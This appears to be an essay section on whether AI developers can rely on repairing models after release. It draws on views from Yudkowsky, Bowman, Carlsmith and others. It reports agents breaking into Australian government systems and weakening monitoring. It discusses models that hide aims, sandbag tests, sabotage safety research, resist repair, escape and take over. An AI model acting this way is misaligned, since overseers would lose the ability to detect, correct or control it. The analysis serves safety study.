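Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to arguing that monitoring can replace testing before release, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity. They agree with Marchant and Stevens that approaches based on analysing or avoiding risks in advance are "poorly suited to AI", because the risks are hard to identify before deployment. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when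 they already suspect sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful events and stronger defences against known dangers. Many of these require work before any harm occurs. Their essay is also about how governments should regulate a technology, not whether a company should test its product. They describe deception by AI models as an engineering problem to deal with during development as well as deployment. They also attribute the success of Waymo, a self-driving car company, partly to its cautious rollout, and contrast it with Cruise, which expanded more aggressively and lost its licence.

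So none of these writers defends replacing tests with repair. Anyone who did would have to extend their arguments beyond what they claim.

### Whether minor failures give warning

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reason to expect a warning. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations extend trust gradually, so a robot that made such mistakes would never get control of anything important. OpenAI's view that progress is steady also supports expecting a warning, because if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its worst failure should be only slightly worse than those people have already seen.

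Mowshowitz objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that progress also comes in jumps. He thinks the most dangerous jumps are still to come, because a large gain in ability could both defeat existing safeguards and make a failure more harmful. He supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

OpenAI's long-running model is a small example of such a jump. Its predecessors gave up when they hit a restriction, so OpenAI had no minor breakout to learn from.

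The more basic problem is that a failure may stay minor only because the model has little power, and a model that can detect this may behave well until it has more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades, compares relying on that early good behavior to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The test fails because an intelligent thief would return the ten dollars to get the billion.

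Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can examine a model's internals and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. That may be true, but the paperclip robot example doesn't support their case. The robot gets caught because it is too foolish to hide what it is doing, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a robot that pays for the paperclips while someone is watching.

OpenAI takes a middle position in its 2025 document, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

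### Whether anyone notices

Barak cites a remark by his former colleague Butler Lampson that a house's alarm, not its lock, keeps burglars away. An attacker has to get past a model's refusal of harmful requests only once, but if the developer also monitors for such requests, the attacker has to avoid detection every time.

Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of an attacker's requests, and each attempt is independent. The attacker then has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If a monitor flags only 5 percent of the requests, it also has a 92 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 50. A monitor that misses most requests can therefore be more useful than a model that refuses most of them, provided someone responds to the flag in time.

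Real attempts aren't independent, though, because an attacker who finds a wording that the monitor misses can use it again. The calculation also works best for people who need many tries. If the model itself is the source of the harm, one try may be enough, and the model may have information about how the monitor works.

OpenAI's break-ins in 2026 show how a developer can miss a warning. The Medicare breach came a month before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI discovered the breach only after the later attack led it to look.

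Repeated repair can also make the checks less trustworthy. Bowman warns that each round of catching a problem, retraining the model and checking it again creates some selection pressure for models that pass the checks without being safe. How much this matters depends partly on how often training produces a good model.

For example, suppose the checks catch 99 of every 100 misaligned models and never reject a well-aligned one. The developer keeps training new versions until one passes. If half of all attempts produce a well-aligned model, about 1 percent of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 produces a well-aligned model, about half of the models that pass will be misaligned, even though the checks are just as accurate.

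A long series of warnings followed by a clean result is therefore less reassuring than a clean result at the start. Bowman thinks a developer with a full set of excellent bumpers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three bumpers and some bad luck, he thinks even a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through.

### Repair speed and capability growth

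AI developers can often repair a model quickly. OpenAI took about four days to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, and it could pause its long-running model without asking anyone outside the company. These two cases are the strongest evidence that developers can repair a model in time.

But some repairs depend on other people. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI said the model had made the agency's server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agency checked that inbox once a day. Services Australia informed Australia's signals intelligence agency four days after reading the email, and first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. OpenAI said it had held back its email to finish investigating and give a detailed account. Better monitoring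 software would not have removed these later delays. More generally, Barak says that institutions adapt much more slowly than AI improves.

METR measures that improvement with a *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, they will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. The table shows this growth over some delays from AI and chips.

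| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizons over that period |
|---|---|---|
| From the GPT-4o update to its withdrawal | 4 days | 3 percent |
| From the Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 12 weeks | 1.7 times |
| A chip respin | 3 to 6 months | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| From AMD's first EntrySign fixes to Ubuntu's partial support | 16 months | 22 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

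A fault in a released model doesn't get worse just because newer models are improving. The danger is that a developer will release the next model before it has learned from the last one. Suppose a minor form of some failure appears at one time horizon, and a serious form appears when the horizon is *k* times longer. Then

warning time = 3.6 × log₂ *k* months

If the serious form requires tasks eight times as long as the minor form does, the developer has almost 11 months to learn from the minor form, but only 3.6 months, about as long as the quickest respin, if the tasks are twice as long. These figures are only a rough guide, because a time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can do, not how dangerous the model is.

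Warning times may also be getting shorter. Another METR study, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimated that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's contribution to AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

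Faster AI could also speed up repair. Models already search conversations for failures and help engineers fix code, so a developer might diagnose in a day a problem that used to take a month. But this won't help much when the slowest step is waiting for government officials to read an email, or when the developer can't trust the model doing the repair.

### Harm that starts before release

According to OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia*, the intrusions into Australian government sites happened during internal training and evaluation. A developer relying on repair might therefore be wrong to assume that its model can't do much harm until customers have it.

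Internal use can also cause harm that no outsider sees. AI companies increasingly use models to do AI research, including research on safety. Bowman worries that a misaligned model could sabotage this work, or deliberately perform badly on tests to hide what it can do. The company might then use flawed tests and monitors on its next model. Even if the company later found the original fault, it would still have to work out which results the faulty model had affected. Bowman therefore counts internal research as part of a model's rollout, and wants developers to audit the model before using it this way.

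Someone who favours repair could point out that a company can monitor its own staff's use of a model much more closely than the public's, which is a good reason to start with internal use. But if the company does no testing before that, it will first use the untested model on its own code, possibly including the code meant to monitor the model.

### Whether people can tolerate what remains

People accept some harm from almost every useful product. Aviation may be the best precedent for learning from failures in use. Barak notes that only about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but that it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold. He doubts that we will have nearly that long with AI. Aircraft makers also test new planes before those planes carry passengers, so aviation is a precedent for combining testing with repair.

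Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument for tolerance. They argue that society can stop much of the harm outside the model. An email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Companies that sell biological materials can screen their customers no matter where those customers got their instructions. If these defences work, a failure the developer missed will do less damage.

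But not all of these defences work yet. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in areas such as pandemic prevention. A developer that relies on society's defences has to consider only the ones that exist when it releases the model.

The people harmed may also have had no say in the decision. Passengers choose to fly, but the Australian agencies weren't using the OpenAI model that broke into their systems.

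Barak and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about the worst case. Barak argues that humanity can survive a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that isn't aligned, and compares such an AI to North Korea's leader, a badly misaligned person with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky expects a serious mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving nobody to repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter.

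### The Viking 1 lander

Yudkowsky restated his case in 2026 with the story of Viking 1, a NASA spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Nobody could go to Mars to repair the lander, so its engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. By 1982 its battery was wearing out, and on November 11 NASA sent an update to change when the battery stopped discharging.

The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the lander's antenna. The antenna then pointed the wrong way, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one that might have corrected the mistake. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

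Yudkowsky argues that the update system gave NASA a way to cope with the lander being inaccessible but didn't make it accessible, and that the system itself could break. He compares this to an aeroplane, which still has weight after someone attaches wings to it. He thinks AI developers make the same mistake when they treat a plan for correcting a superintelligence as proof that they will get more than one chance.

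His other examples deal with different reasons for hope. NASA had extensive relevant experience when it launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992, and it could test equipment in vacuum chambers. The probe stopped communicating 11 months later, just before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had slowly leaked past a valve and caused an explosion, under conditions that no test on Earth had fully reproduced.

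Steady progress in AI helps a developer only if the developer can respond faster than the danger grows. France had ten years to prepare for a German invasion and built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts. In 1940, German troops came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders had thought possible. The invasion was gradual in that units crossed the border one after another, but France couldn't build new forts between crossings.

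The Viking comparison has limits. The fault was in an update written on Earth, and NASA might have caught it by first trying the update on a copy of the lander. The case therefore supports testing repairs more strongly than it supports the claim that some failures are impossible to foresee. The loss also did little harm, because the lander's battery was already failing. And a developer can switch off its own servers much more easily than NASA could reach Mars, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on the further claim that a sufficiently capable AI could stop people from switching it off.

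### When failure would prevent another try

Yudkowsky often describes this danger as having to succeed on the *first critical try*, meaning the first attempt at something whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Carlsmith tries to make the idea more precise in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He points out that, taken literally, even drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. So the possibility of a final failure makes an action reckless only if that failure is also reasonably likely.

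For AI, Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment AI systems first gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could gain this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would be possible | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
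| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from others | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over by working together | Preventing AIs from coordinating, and relying less on some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs could seek power separately within a short period, and together leave humans powerless | Very difficult, since stopping them from coordinating isn't enough |
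| Long-term correlation | The same thing could happen over a longer period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

Repair is most useful in the last case. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from a laboratory and copying itself onto computers in one country, and another AI later doing the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may regain control after the first before the second begins, but they probably won't if the gap is only a few days. There may be no time for repair if a single AI can already take over.

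Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid ever giving one AI that much power, and should try to. He is less hopeful about preventing groups of AIs from having it, because people will probably need some powerful AIs to defend against others. He also warns that developers may not know when the first critical try is happening, and that more may follow.

Developers can still learn from failures that don't threaten everyone. Carlsmith says they might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from those attempts. He also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

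The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a related reply to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, and he accuses Yudkowsky of often blurring the first point with the claim that they can't learn anything that way.

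Yudkowsky answers that he never claimed nothing can be learned. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes, and the Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without those lessons, but they weren't enough. He doubts that experiments with weaker AIs will teach developers enough either, because those experiments are safe only while the AI can't overpower anyone, and that will change.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about more than their exchange suggests. They disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker models will apply to much stronger ones, and neither has a way to measure it. OpenAI's simulations of deployment predicted changes between similar models fairly well, but its researchers didn't expect this to show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in ability.

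Bowman expects his own approach to start failing once models reason much better than people. He hopes that by then, models about as capable as human experts will be doing much of the safety research. Barak doubts that the timing will be so convenient. He expects AI to be deeply built into society, including in dangerous uses, by the time anyone has a truly superhuman safety researcher. If Barak is right, companies can't postpone the hardest safety work until better models can do it.

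Bowman suggests a partial test of a developer's checks, in which a team that knows all of them deliberately trains a misaligned model to get past the checks. If the team succeeds, the checks need improvement. The developer learns less if the team fails, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

### Ordinary defects and models that resist correction

The four premises are much easier to defend when the defect is an ordinary one, such as flattery or a mistaken answer, than when the model can hide its behaviour or interfere with its own repair.

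| Premise | Ordinary defect | Model able to resist correction |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures come first | Often true, though a new ability can bring a new failure without warning | Disputed, because the model may behave well until it has more power |
| Someone notices | True if the failure is common and visible, often false if it is rare or users believe a wrong answer | Disputed, because the model may hide the evidence |
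| Repair arrives in time | Often true on the developer's own servers, false for downloaded copies | Disputed, because the model may interfere with the repair |
| People can tolerate the rest | Often true, unless the harm is serious and permanent | False if humans lose control, but people dispute whether that could happen |

A developer can often make up for one weak safeguard against ordinary defects by strengthening another. For example, it can keep the rollout small if it expects to notice failures slowly, or test a part more thoroughly if it can't repair that part.

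Repair is harder to rely on when a model resists correction, because the same behaviour can defeat several premises at once. A model that hides its aims gives no early warning, leaves little for a monitor to find, and delays any repair until it has more power. A developer that relied only on repair might see the same clean record from this model as from a safe one.

Current models don't fit neatly into either group. The OpenAI agents were doing routine coding work, yet they weakened the company's monitoring, which was meant to catch their mistakes.
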